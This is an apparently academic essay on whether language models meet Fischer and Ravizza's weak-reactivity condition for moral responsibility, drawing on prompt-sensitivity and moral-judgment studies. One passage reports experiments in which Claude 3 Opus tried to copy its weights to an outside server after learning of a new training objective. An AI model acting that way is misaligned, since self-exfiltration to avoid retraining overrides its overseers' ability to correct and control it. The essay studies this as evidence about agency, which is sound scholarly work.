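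The paper is even more permissive about social pressure. It predicts that a reason-responsive model will adjust its judgment under such pressure. When the models later reviewed their answers, they described the pressure's influence as undue. Some of them revised their approach, and the paper counts this as reason-responsiveness too. If giving in to the friends and taking it back both count, almost any change would. The models' ratings of outcomes don't inspire much confidence either, since two models gave values such as −105 and −175 on a scale from −100 to +100.

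The paper also rates reason-responsiveness as "Limited" in a smart thermostat, "Medium" in a dog, and "High" in both a language model and a human being. It defends this as a strength of treating agency as a matter of degree. But the thermostat gets a rating only because its behavior changes when its input changes.

A more recent paper, Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026), takes a low threshold from Fischer and Ravizza themselves. Sekatskaya argues that companies should seek a kind of social contract with advanced AI systems instead of controlling them by threatening to modify or delete them. One of her five marks of digital agency is weak reasons-responsiveness. A person or machine meets this condition if there is some alternative scenario in which it can recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. She cites the 1998 book for this, but it is Fischer and Ravizza's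 older condition on the whole mechanism, which they gave up in that book. The difference matters little here, because both conditions require only one scenario. Sekatskaya concludes that current reasoning models meet hers.

The evidence she gives is better than the threshold she sets. She points out that developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, and that these aims often conflict. Someone assessing a friend's mediocre novel can't be both perfectly honest and perfectly kind, and no fixed rule determines where to compromise. She thinks a model can handle such cases only if it keeps track of people's reasons.

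She also cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to an outside server in 35 to 80 percent of runs. In baseline runs, where the model had no information about a new training objective, it did so in 0.5 percent of runs.

The gap between these rates is good evidence that the information made a difference, but a threshold of one scenario doesn't require a gap. Without the information, the model already makes an attempt in 0.5 percent of runs. If the information had changed nothing, anyone who ran the experiment often enough would still have found a case in which the model received the information and made an attempt. Sekatskaya could drop the low threshold and base her argument on the difference in rates.

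### What "trivial" could mean

A critic who calls a condition trivial may mean that logic guarantees it, the way it guarantees that tomorrow will be either rainy or not rainy. Weak reactivity is not trivial in this sense, because a program that pays every invoice regardless of its contents fails the condition. So does a thief who would take the book even if it meant his family's deaths.

The critic may instead mean that every member of some class meets the condition. Perhaps all language models are weakly reactive, just as all of them have a vocabulary. Fischer wanted a condition that nearly every adult who knowingly does wrong would meet, so it counts in favor of his theory if they do. Universal satisfaction is a problem only if some members of the class ought to fail, as the critic thinks erratic models should.

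Finally, the critic may mean that something can meet the condition through the wrong cause. Suppose a safety inspector passes any smoke alarm that sounds at least once when there is smoke. Given enough time, an alarm that goes off at random because of a loose wire will pass, even though the smoke didn't trigger it. Logic doesn't guarantee that every alarm will pass, since one without a battery fails, and the test would be fairly good if alarms never had loose wires.

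The argument needs triviality of this last kind, because its fifth premise is about models that meet the condition *regardless of how they treat reasons*, and so about why they meet it. The claim that every prompt-sensitive model is weakly reactive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to establish this kind of triviality. If every model were weakly reactive because it was good at acting on reasons, Fischer and Ravizza would have nothing to fix. But if a single erratic model met the condition because of its sensitivity to word order, the condition would be flawed even if every other model failed it.

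### One prompt, many runs

The argument so far depends on changing the prompt. Sampling allows a stronger version, in which the prompt stays the same and the reason has no influence.

Suppose that the invoice model must answer "pay," "refuse" or "ask," where "ask" sends the invoice back to the clerk. The model computes a score for each word, called a logit. A word with logit z has a probability of e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three words, where T is the temperature. Let the logits be 6 for "pay," 2 for "refuse" and 0 for "ask," with the temperature at 1. Then e⁶ is about 403.4, e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, which add up to about 411.8. The probability is about 98 percent for "pay," about 1.8 percent for "refuse" and about 0.24 percent for "ask."

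Now suppose that these logits are the same whether the bank account on the invoice is right or wrong. If the clerk submits an invoice with a wrong account in 100 separate runs, the chance that the model never refuses is (1 − 0.0179)¹⁰⁰, or about 16 percent, so the chance of at least one refusal is about 84 percent. In a run with a refusal, there is a sufficient reason to refuse and the model refuses, even though the wrong account had no effect on its output.

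A second model might have the same logits for good invoices but swap the scores for paying and refusing when the account is wrong. For both models, there is a scenario in which a sufficient reason is present and the model acts accordingly. Telling them apart requires comparing their refusal rates. The blind model refuses 1.8 percent of invoices whether the account is right or wrong, while the second refuses 1.8 percent when the account is right and about 98 percent when it is wrong.

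The critic has a further argument about models that write out their reasoning. If the program samples from the full set of probabilities, any sequence of tokens can appear, except those so unlikely that the computer rounds their probability to zero. The blind model will therefore occasionally write that the account number doesn't match, and then refuse. It would write the same sentence just as often about an invoice with the correct account, so it only appears to recognize a reason and act on it.

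How far this version reaches depends on how the program picks its tokens. Besides lowering the temperature, an operator can truncate the sampling. In a common method called top-p, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, discards the others and samples from what remains. Greedy decoding is another name for a temperature of zero. For the blind model, these settings give the following results:

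| Setting | Pay | Refuse | Ask | At least one refusal in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.24% | 84% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.034% | 0.0006% | 3.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.99 | 98% | 1.8% | 0 | 84% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes refusals about fifty times rarer, but it doesn't affect the argument, because weak reactivity concerns what is possible, however unlikely. In 10,000 runs at the lower temperature, the chance of at least one refusal would still be over 96 percent. Strict truncation and greedy decoding do affect the argument because they make a refusal impossible for this prompt, so the critic has to go back to rewording the request.

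The same model, with the same insensitivity to bank accounts, would then count as weakly reactive at temperature 1 but might not under greedy decoding. An operator could make it weakly reactive just by raising the temperature. That is absurd, but it is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza only if their condition really does count a random refusal as a reaction to a reason.

### Coins, darts and safes

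A much simpler machine that flips a coin for each invoice, paying on heads and refusing on tails, raises the same problem. It will refuse an invoice with a wrong account half the time, but nobody would say that it responds to the wrong account. If doing otherwise when there is a sufficient reason were enough for weak reactivity, the coin-flipper would be weakly reactive. We can take this as a refutation of the condition or as a sign that the critic has misread it.

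Fischer's distinction between ability and mere possibility supports the charge of misreading. In the debate over whether responsibility requires alternatives, he compares getting responsibility from accidental or random alternatives to getting gold from straw. In what he calls a "No-Difference" argument, he starts with an agent who has no alternatives and supposes for the sake of argument that this is why the agent isn't responsible. He then adds one alternative, in which the agent involuntarily blushes and thereby prompts a neurosurgeon to intervene. Fischer thinks a reasonable person would say that adding the blush can't make the agent responsible.

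The blind model allows a similar test. Under greedy decoding, it pays every time it is given a particular invoice with a wrong account. At temperature 1, it occasionally refuses. Raising the temperature adds an alternative but doesn't make the model any more sensitive to bank accounts, so if it didn't respond to reasons before, it still doesn't. Fischer admits that his own argument rests on intuition and isn't decisive, and he aimed it at a theory of alternatives, not reactivity. But he could hardly dismiss random alternatives in that debate and then accept random refusals as reactions to reasons.

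Philosophers who study abilities face a more general version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* explains that, on the modal analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she does it in some possible world, or set of worlds, that meets a further condition. Versions of the analysis differ over that condition, and one might require, for example, that the world have the same past and laws of nature as ours. Weak reactivity has a similar form, since it requires one possible scenario that meets four clauses.

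The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two objections to the modal analysis in 1975. One is about a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. If doing something in one possible world were enough to have the ability to do it, that one hit would prove the player's ability, since the actual world is a possible world. But he can't repeat the throw, and Kenny denies that the player has this ability.

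Kenny's other objection uses a pack of cards. Anyone can pick a card that is either black or red, but someone who can't see the faces lacks the ability to pick a red card on request, and also lacks the ability to pick a black one. The modal analysis can't allow this if it requires only one suitable world in which she performs the act. If she is able to pick a card that is red or black, there is a suitable world in which she picks one. The card in that world is either red or black, so the analysis implies that she is able to pick a red card or that she is able to pick a black one. Similarly, the coin-flipper can reliably pay or refuse, but it can't refuse *when the account is wrong* in the sense in which a competent clerk can.

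Schwarz raises a similar problem in *Ability and Possibility*. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, and in some possible world she happens to dial the right numbers. An analysis that requires only that something happen in some possible world works well for the statement that hydrangeas can grow in a certain place, where the soil and climate need only allow it, but badly for people trying to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwarz thinks that no way of specifying the relevant worlds guarantees that the action is under the agent's control.

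Philosophers disagree about whether a fluke shows ability. Mandelkern, a philosopher who works on the meaning of "can," notes that if success entails ability, then a lucky success shows ability whether or not the outcome was in the agent's control. He describes the literature as seemingly deadlocked. This dispute gives Fischer and Ravizza little help, because it is about ability and their theory is about control. Someone who says that the darts player "can" hit the bullseye may still agree that he didn't control where the dart went.

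Dispositions raise the same difficulty. A bowling ball would crack if it fell from a high enough building, but nobody calls it fragile. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter discusses a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that avoids this difficulty. They propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a "suitable proportion" of a range of precise cases. A wine glass is fragile because it would break in a large share of ordinary knocks and falls. Vetter is convinced by their argument against relying on a single conditional, but she argues that the cases must be even more specific than they suggest.

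Accounts of ability have moved in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jaster's view that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. On this view, neither one failure nor one lucky success settles whether she has the ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it, and a model that wrongly pays one invoice may still be able to catch bad invoices. Other philosophers keep the modal analysis but require the agent to succeed reliably across a set of nearby worlds rather than in a single world.

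None of this proves that one scenario is too few. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes two things that reliability might mean: control within a given situation, and the availability of the action across a variety of situations. A novice who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded by luck lacks control. On Kikkert's view, only control involves a kind of local necessity.

This distinction gives Fischer and Ravizza a way to answer the critic. Weak reactivity requires very little availability, since one situation is enough, such as the fire that would drive Fred out of his house. But it could still require control within that situation. Fred would presumably flee if the flames were a little higher or the fire began in another room. The blind model, given a wrong account, refuses in about one run in 56 and pays or asks in the others. Reliably doing the right thing in one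 situation is much better evidence of responsiveness than doing it in one lucky run.

The four clauses don't state this distinction explicitly. A possible world includes the result of every random draw, so a world with one lucky run counts like any other. Defenders would have to find the requirement of control in the word "because" or add it to the clauses.

*A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* makes a more radical objection. It reads Fischer and Ravizza as holding that the ability to respond to reasons is just a set of dispositions, although it acknowledges that McKenna denies they are committed to this. The paper argues that dispositions leave out an essential feature of a free agent, that she settles what she will do. Adding chance doesn't supply this feature. A radioactive atom may or may not decay, and a wine glass with a spot that is strong only by chance may or may not break when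 struck, but neither settles what happens.

That describes the coin-flipper well. But the paper raises the same objection to dispositions that track reasons well, including human ones, so the objection can't explain why an erratic model is worse off than a reliable one. The paper also presents the problem as a drawback of such theories, not a refutation.

### Where the argument is open to attack

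The claim that models change their actions after almost any change of prompt is empirical. It may hold for only some models, or for what they write but not for whether they pay. Even a low rate of change would only narrow the problem, because the critic needs just one scenario in which the model acts differently.

The step from doing otherwise in the presence of a reason to being weakly reactive looks much harder to justify. It leaves out the requirements that the agent recognize the reason and act because of it, so the coin-flipper would count as weakly reactive too. It also depends on the same kind of mechanism operating when the prompt is reworded or the output is resampled.

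Another reply is that weak reactivity is only half of moderate reasons-responsiveness. The other half, regular receptivity, might exclude the erratic model even if weak reactivity doesn't. If all these replies fail, Fischer and Ravizza can still give up the first premise and require more than one scenario, which Fischer was already willing to consider because of the Fred case.

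## How much current models change with the wording of a prompt

The triviality argument's second premise is that a prompt-sensitive model changes its action after almost any change to its prompt. Researchers have rewritten prompts in many small ways and counted how often the answers change, and their results show that the premise is far too strong. But the critic needs only one scenario, so it also matters whether any model is never affected by irrelevant changes.

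### Early measurements and their scoring

Much of the support for the premise that language models are prompt-sensitive comes from work on older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it and the spacing between fields. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

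These numbers depend partly on how researchers score the answers. Sclar and colleagues checked either which valid answer the model gave the highest probability or whether its output began with the expected answer. A model that writes "I would go with B" fails the second check even if B is right.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model instead read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring method.

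A model's answers can change across templates even when its average accuracy doesn't, because a template can correct one answer and spoil another. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73 percent of the questions, and right under only some templates on the other 27 percent. These models used greedy decoding, so the differences came from the templates, not from sampling.

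The critic can also consider the worst wording of a prompt instead of an average one. *RobustAlpacaEval*, a benchmark described in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), tests models on equivalent versions of the same prompt. Even strong open models did much worse on the worst version of a prompt, and it was often hard to predict which version that would be.

### A model's disagreement with itself

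Because sampling alone can change an answer, researchers also need to know how often two runs of an unchanged prompt disagree. Suppose a model approves a certain invoice 95 percent of the time. The chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. If a researcher rewords the request and 9.5 percent of the verdicts differ, the rewording may have had no effect. If the new wording lowers the approval rate to 85 percent, the chance of disagreement between one run of each prompt rises to 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85, or 18.5 percent, and the increase over 9.5 percent is the evidence that the rewording had an effect.

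This correction can change the conclusion. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports how often models changed their answers on 198 items when the prompt stayed the same and when it contained different practice examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5 percent of its answers on the unchanged prompt and 6.8 percent with new examples, so the examples clearly had an effect. GPT-5.4 changed 11.6 percent and 14.4 percent. Most of GPT-5.4's changes were noise, but someone who saw only the second figure for each model would think it was about twice as sensitive to the examples as Claude.

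The amount of noise also depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained about 36 percent of the variation in how original the outputs were, and repeated sampling explained 11 percent. For fluency, the prompt explained only 4 percent and sampling 34 percent. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures sensitivity without fully separating these two sources, so it treats its figure for the prompt as an upper bound.

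Comparing the two rates can also hide a real effect. If a model is equally likely to give either answer to the old prompt, a run of that prompt and a run of the new one will disagree half the time, no matter how much the new wording changes the probabilities. So finding no more disagreement from rewording than from repetition is only weak evidence that the wording made no difference.

### Moral verdicts on retold stories

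Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both rates for moral judgments. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged every original post three times. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Its most common verdict on a post became the baseline.

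Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the point of view, by removing the forum's jargon from the first-person story or retelling it in the third person. The other six added a persuasive line, such as a claim that all the narrator's friends took their side. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

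The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count a verdict as a flip if it differs from the baseline. The flip rates were 7.5 percent for surface edits, 24.3 percent for changes in point of view and 10.8 percent for persuasive lines. More than nine in ten verdicts stayed the same after a surface edit, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models change their verdicts after almost any change of prompt.

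The table gives each model's flip rates and how often its three verdicts on the same original post were not all identical. The last three columns come from a smaller test that changed only the instructions, not the post.

| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt | No instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
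| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface edits are largely within the noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on about 4 to 13 percent of posts. This conclusion seems slightly too strong. Their measure of noise counts a post if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas a flip depends on a single new run, which has fewer chances to differ. If a model chooses between only two verdicts on a post, the chance that one more run of the original post would differ from the baseline is between a third and two-thirds of the published figure. For GPT-4.1 that is roughly 1.3 to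 2.6 percent, well below its flip rate of 7.3 percent, so irrelevant edits probably do change a few of its verdicts. For DeepSeek V3 the range is about 4.5 to 8.9 percent, and noise could account for all of its flips.

The flips from changes in point of view exceed the noise in every model, but they are harder to interpret. People who tell their own story may leave out whatever makes them look bad, so judging a first-person account differently from a neutral report is not obviously a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how much intent or agency it implies. For the retold stories, they also replaced the forum's verdict acronyms with plainer phrases, which may explain some of the flips. The persuasive lines are even harder to treat as irrelevant changes, since an admission that "this isn't the first time" may be a reason to blame the narrator.

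The changes to the instructions are more like the clerk's reworded request, because they add nothing to the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user prompt to the system prompt flipped 22.5 percent. A model that gives consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated may still change many of them when the same instructions are rearranged. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when nothing changed, but it flipped 39 percent of its verdicts when the instructions moved, while Claude flipped only 11 percent.

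These rates probably overstate how often the instructions matter for ordinary posts. The test used 100 original posts, divided equally among four types of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable.

The 55 percent for prompts without instructions is also hard to interpret. The models often gave free-form advice, and another model had to infer which verdict it implied. That model agreed with two human raters on only 48 and 56 percent of the responses they checked. A model that gives advice because nobody asked for a verdict is also doing a different task, so a different implied verdict doesn't necessarily mean that its judgment has changed.

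Written reasoning didn't remove the problem. Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent on the larger sample used to test instructions. The original four models flipped more often when they were already unsure. An edit was about twice as likely to flip a model's verdict on posts where its verdicts varied a lot from run to run as on posts where they hardly varied.

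### Irrelevant stories before a moral choice

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added material that has even less to do with the question. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. One story describes a quiet breakfast with a newspaper, another describes someone brushing out an elaborate hairdo, and a third describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs someone's sleeve at a train station. The model reads the story, then the word "Later", and then a moral question.

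The researchers measured how far each story moved the probabilities of the possible answers, rather than counting flips. This largely avoids the noise from sampling, but the probabilities can shift without changing the most likely answer.

On clear-cut questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, pleasant stories moved GPT-4.1's probabilities by an average of 0.15 percentage points and unpleasant stories by 1.4 points. On difficult dilemmas, where each option breaks some moral rule, the average shift was 10 to 11 points for every type of story. Three much smaller models were less steady overall. Unpleasant stories moved Llama-3.2-3B's probabilities by 31 points even on the clear-cut questions, compared with 3 points for Gemma-3-4B and 5 for Qwen3-4B.

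The effect on judgments of other people was much larger. Shaw and colleagues gave the models 500 everyday situations and asked whether the conduct was good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 55 percent with no story to 87 percent after an unpleasant story, and Gemma-3-4B's rose from 51 percent to nearly 100 percent. Shifts of this size must change many verdicts, even under greedy decoding. In a separate test on the clear-cut choices, telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect.

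The difference between clear and difficult cases matters for weak reactivity, which requires a *sufficient* reason to do otherwise. An invoice with the wrong bank account is a fairly clear case, and GPT-4.1's choices changed very little in clear cases. Unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of the moral choice from almost exactly 100 percent to 98.6 percent. That drop would seldom change the model's choice under greedy decoding, but sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce about one immoral choice in 70 runs.

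### The newest models

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to answer surveys while playing human respondents. In one test, they asked the same value-laden question in different words. Eight of the models gave consistent answers 100 percent of the time, and the ninth did so 90 percent of the time. People were consistent about 85 percent of the time, so requiring perfect consistency would exclude them too.

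This gives the critic a very clear counterexample to the second premise. But the same models were less consistent in other tests. When Chidichimo and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a question about politics, the share of Mistral Small's answers in one category fell by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people and almost nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions 54 percent of the time, while people did so 73 percent of the time.

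In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026. The exam has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

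Some of this drop comes from requiring sixteen right answers instead of one. A model that is right 97.8 percent of the time, with random errors, would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy on single tries but scored 92.4 percent on the stricter measure, so its errors must cluster on a few prompts. It was also consistent from run to run, with only about a 0.4 percent chance that four answers to the same prompt would include both right and wrong ones. For Claude Opus 5.5 the chance was 6.4 percent, partly because safety filters blocked some of its responses.

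The exam measures more than sensitivity to wording. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture, and the right answer may change as well. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests it was harder for them than the other three. The researchers also kept only prompts that some earlier model had failed, so the results overstate how often models make mistakes on ordinary requests. Misread images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the stricter measure.

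The model sometimes failed to respond to a relevant change in the prompt, which is the opposite of the error the critic expects. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, it accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though the prompt had changed a crucial detail.

### A weaker premise

The claim that models change their behavior after almost any change of prompt is therefore false of the models in these tests, including several that are now old. The critic can instead make the much weaker claim that, for at least one prompt containing a sufficient reason to do otherwise, an irrelevant feature of the prompt leads the model to do otherwise.

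In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers and either picked a winner or declared a tie, first under the default instructions and then under seven alternatives. Of 496 outcomes, 30 (about 6 percent) changed under all seven alternatives, and 334 (about 67 percent) changed under at least one. Some of these changes were noise, and outright reversals of the winner were uncommon. Still, the premise that almost any change in wording alters the output fits far fewer cases than the premise that at least one change does. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also counts cases with at least one change, by measuring the share of questions to which a model gives at least two different answers across paraphrases. This measure is closer to what the critic needs than an average flip rate.

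Fischer and Ravizza's defenders might reply that the weaker premise is still doubtful in clear cases. In the earlier calculation, a model that ignores bank accounts almost certainly refuses at least one of fifty bad invoices, but this assumes that accidents of wording are independent. The newer results suggest that they cluster. A strong model might handle thousands of plain invoices without one accident, and adding more plain invoices would then do little to support the critic's argument.

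But the critic can choose harder cases than plain invoices. Weak reactivity allows any scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, and a sufficient reason needn't be obvious. The wrong account number might differ from the right one by a single digit in a blurry scan, with a long complaint from the supplier attached. Then the model may be about equally likely to pay or not, and a small change in wording could determine which it does.

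These experiments measured answers and verdicts. None asked a model to make a payment, and the rates could be quite different for tool calls. But even a very low rate would be enough for the critic's argument, and no finite test can show that the rate is zero across all possible prompts.

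## Changing an action and changing it for a reason

Even a perfect count of how often a model changes its action would not show whether it ever recognizes a sufficient reason and acts because of it. Todd and Tognazzini call the clause containing "for that reason" crucial. Without those words, weak reactivity would cover an agent who recognizes a reason and acts in line with it only by coincidence.

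### Fitting a reason by accident

A hotel guest runs downstairs for no particular reason, and the hotel turns out to be on fire. The fire was an excellent reason to run, but he didn't run because of it. Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, uses this case to argue that someone responds to a reason only if the match between the action and the reason is not an accident. He finds the same structure in knowledge. If a brick hits someone on the head and makes him believe that his hotel is on fire, he doesn't know that it is, even if he is right. Moral credit is similar, since a man who rescues a drowning child only to impress his crush does the right thing from an unrelated motive.

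An invoice model that refuses a bad invoice only because of the word order is in the same position as the hotel guest.

A reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the person acts. Heering shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber named Miriam realizes that her climbing partner is plotting to drop her into a crevasse and that she has only moments left to stop him. The realization makes her so nervous that she drops him. Her strong reason to drop him caused her to do it, but she did it out of nervousness, not for that reason. Philosophers call cases like this causal deviance.

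Something similar can happen with a language model, because it can take in only a limited amount of text. Suppose that a supplier reports the theft of its bank account and attaches a police file so long that the system cuts off the clerk's instruction to pay, so the model pays nothing. The theft led to this outcome through the police file, but any document of that length would have had the same effect.

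### A stolen account and a new office

In a hypothetical case, two models, A and B, each work as a payment agent for the same company. Both pay an ordinary invoice from a regular supplier. A researcher then adds a message from the supplier. In one version, the supplier says that a thief has taken over the bank account on the invoice, which is a sufficient reason to withhold payment. In the control version, the supplier says that it has moved offices but kept the same bank account, which is no reason to withhold payment. Each model handles each version 100 times.

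| Model | Withholds after theft message | Withholds after office message | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| B | 62 | 3 | 59 |

In the control, where the supplier has merely moved, A withholds payment almost as often as it does with the theft message, while B rarely withholds it. From the runs with the theft message alone, the models would seem to respond to theft equally well.

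A's difference is small enough to be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, its 95 percent confidence interval is about −10 to +18 percentage points, so A may not respond to the theft at all. B's interval is about 49 to 69 points. The researcher would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

Suppose she does all these runs, and the 4-point difference is real and persists however she words the two messages. Then A withholds payment because of the theft in a few runs out of every hundred. Weak reactivity requires only one such scenario. If A also recognizes the theft as a reason and the theft affects its action in the right way, A is weakly reactive, even though it withholds payment more than half the time when the supplier has only moved offices.

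This makes the condition easy to satisfy, but not trivial. Suppose a model withholds 60 percent of payments regardless of what the message reports. It would do the right thing in many runs with the theft message, but never because of the theft. Even if it were also extremely sensitive to word order, it would fail the fourth clause, so prompt sensitivity is not enough for weak reactivity.

The difference between an easily met condition and an empty one matters because the triviality argument is about models that meet the condition *regardless of how they treat reasons*. Model A would meet it because of how it treats reasons, although it treats them badly. A critic can still object that the condition is too weak for something as important as moral responsibility. But that is Mele's objection about Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave his house only if it were on fire, and it doesn't depend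 on prompt sensitivity.

B's result has a weakness too, because the office message differs from the theft message both in the reason and in having no alarming words. B might withhold payment whenever it encounters the word "stolen," so the researcher should also try a message saying that the supplier's delivery van was stolen. If B withholds 60 payments in that case, it is reacting to the word and not to the danger of paying a thief. She could also report the theft without the word, for instance by writing that a stranger now controls the account, since one control can exclude only some of the accidental explanations.

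### What makes a single run count

Suppose A withholds payment in one run with the theft message. Whether it did so because of the theft depends on what "because" requires, and Heering distinguishes two accounts.

Heering calls the standard account modalism. It holds that an action is non-accidentally connected to a reason if the reason is present in a sufficient proportion of the relevant scenarios in which the agent performs the action. Heering asks only for a sufficient proportion because even a moderately good table soccer player, who would miss in some similar situations, can score through skill. A withheld 120 payments, and 62 of them (52 percent) followed the theft message, hardly more than the 50 percent expected from a model that ignored the messages. B withheld 65, of which 62 (95 percent) followed the theft message.

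These percentages depend on which scenarios count as relevant. The researcher sent both messages equally often. If only one message in a hundred reported a theft and the rest a move, thefts would account for about 17 percent of the payments B withheld, even though B would be the same model. Comparing how often B withholds payment after each message avoids this problem.

If modalism is correct, weak reactivity is harder to satisfy than its name suggests. One scenario is still enough, but it counts only if the action and the reason go together across many other scenarios. Model A would probably fail this test. The critic's one lucky refusal would also fail, because similar refusals don't reliably occur when, and only when, the reason is present.

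Heering rejects modalism in favor of what he calls explanationism, the view that an action is a response to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, whatever happens in other scenarios. More exactly, there must be a single explanation of why the reason and the action occur together, one that doesn't split into independent parts. In the hotel, faulty wiring might explain the fire and a whim might explain the running, but these are two independent explanations, so combining them doesn't meet this requirement.

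His main argument uses cases in which something that plays no part in the actual events distorts the pattern across other scenarios. Suppose a model withholds 62 percent of payments at random, and a separate program releases any payment held back without good cause. Together, they withhold 62 payments after the theft message and none after the office message. The pattern is perfect, but the program did nothing in the theft runs, and the model withheld those payments at random. Conversely, if a nervous manager blocks every payment after the office message, B will look unresponsive to reasons in the company's records, although B still withholds payment after a theft because of the theft.

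Fischer and Ravizza can deal with both examples by holding the mechanism fixed and removing the program and the manager, just as they remove Jerry Garcia from the banjo case. Heering thinks such repairs don't solve the problem in general. His own view fits well with theirs in another respect, because it holds that the actual process determines whether someone acted for a reason. It would also make one scenario truly sufficient. But one run can't show which explanation is correct, so researchers would still need the control as evidence.

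The choice between these accounts therefore matters for A, since explanationism might count it as weakly reactive and modalism probably would not. The accounts agree about a model that ignores the theft completely, at least after outside interference is removed, because neither treats that model's refusals as responses to the theft.

### Moral dilemmas with added context

Experiments on moral judgment have often tested whether relevant changes affect the judgment without also testing irrelevant ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save the hostages.

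GPT-4o rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The first kind of rewrite stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. The second described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. The third replaced strangers with people close to the model's imagined self, so the hostages became "your family." The final collection had 302 original dilemmas and 585 rewrites.

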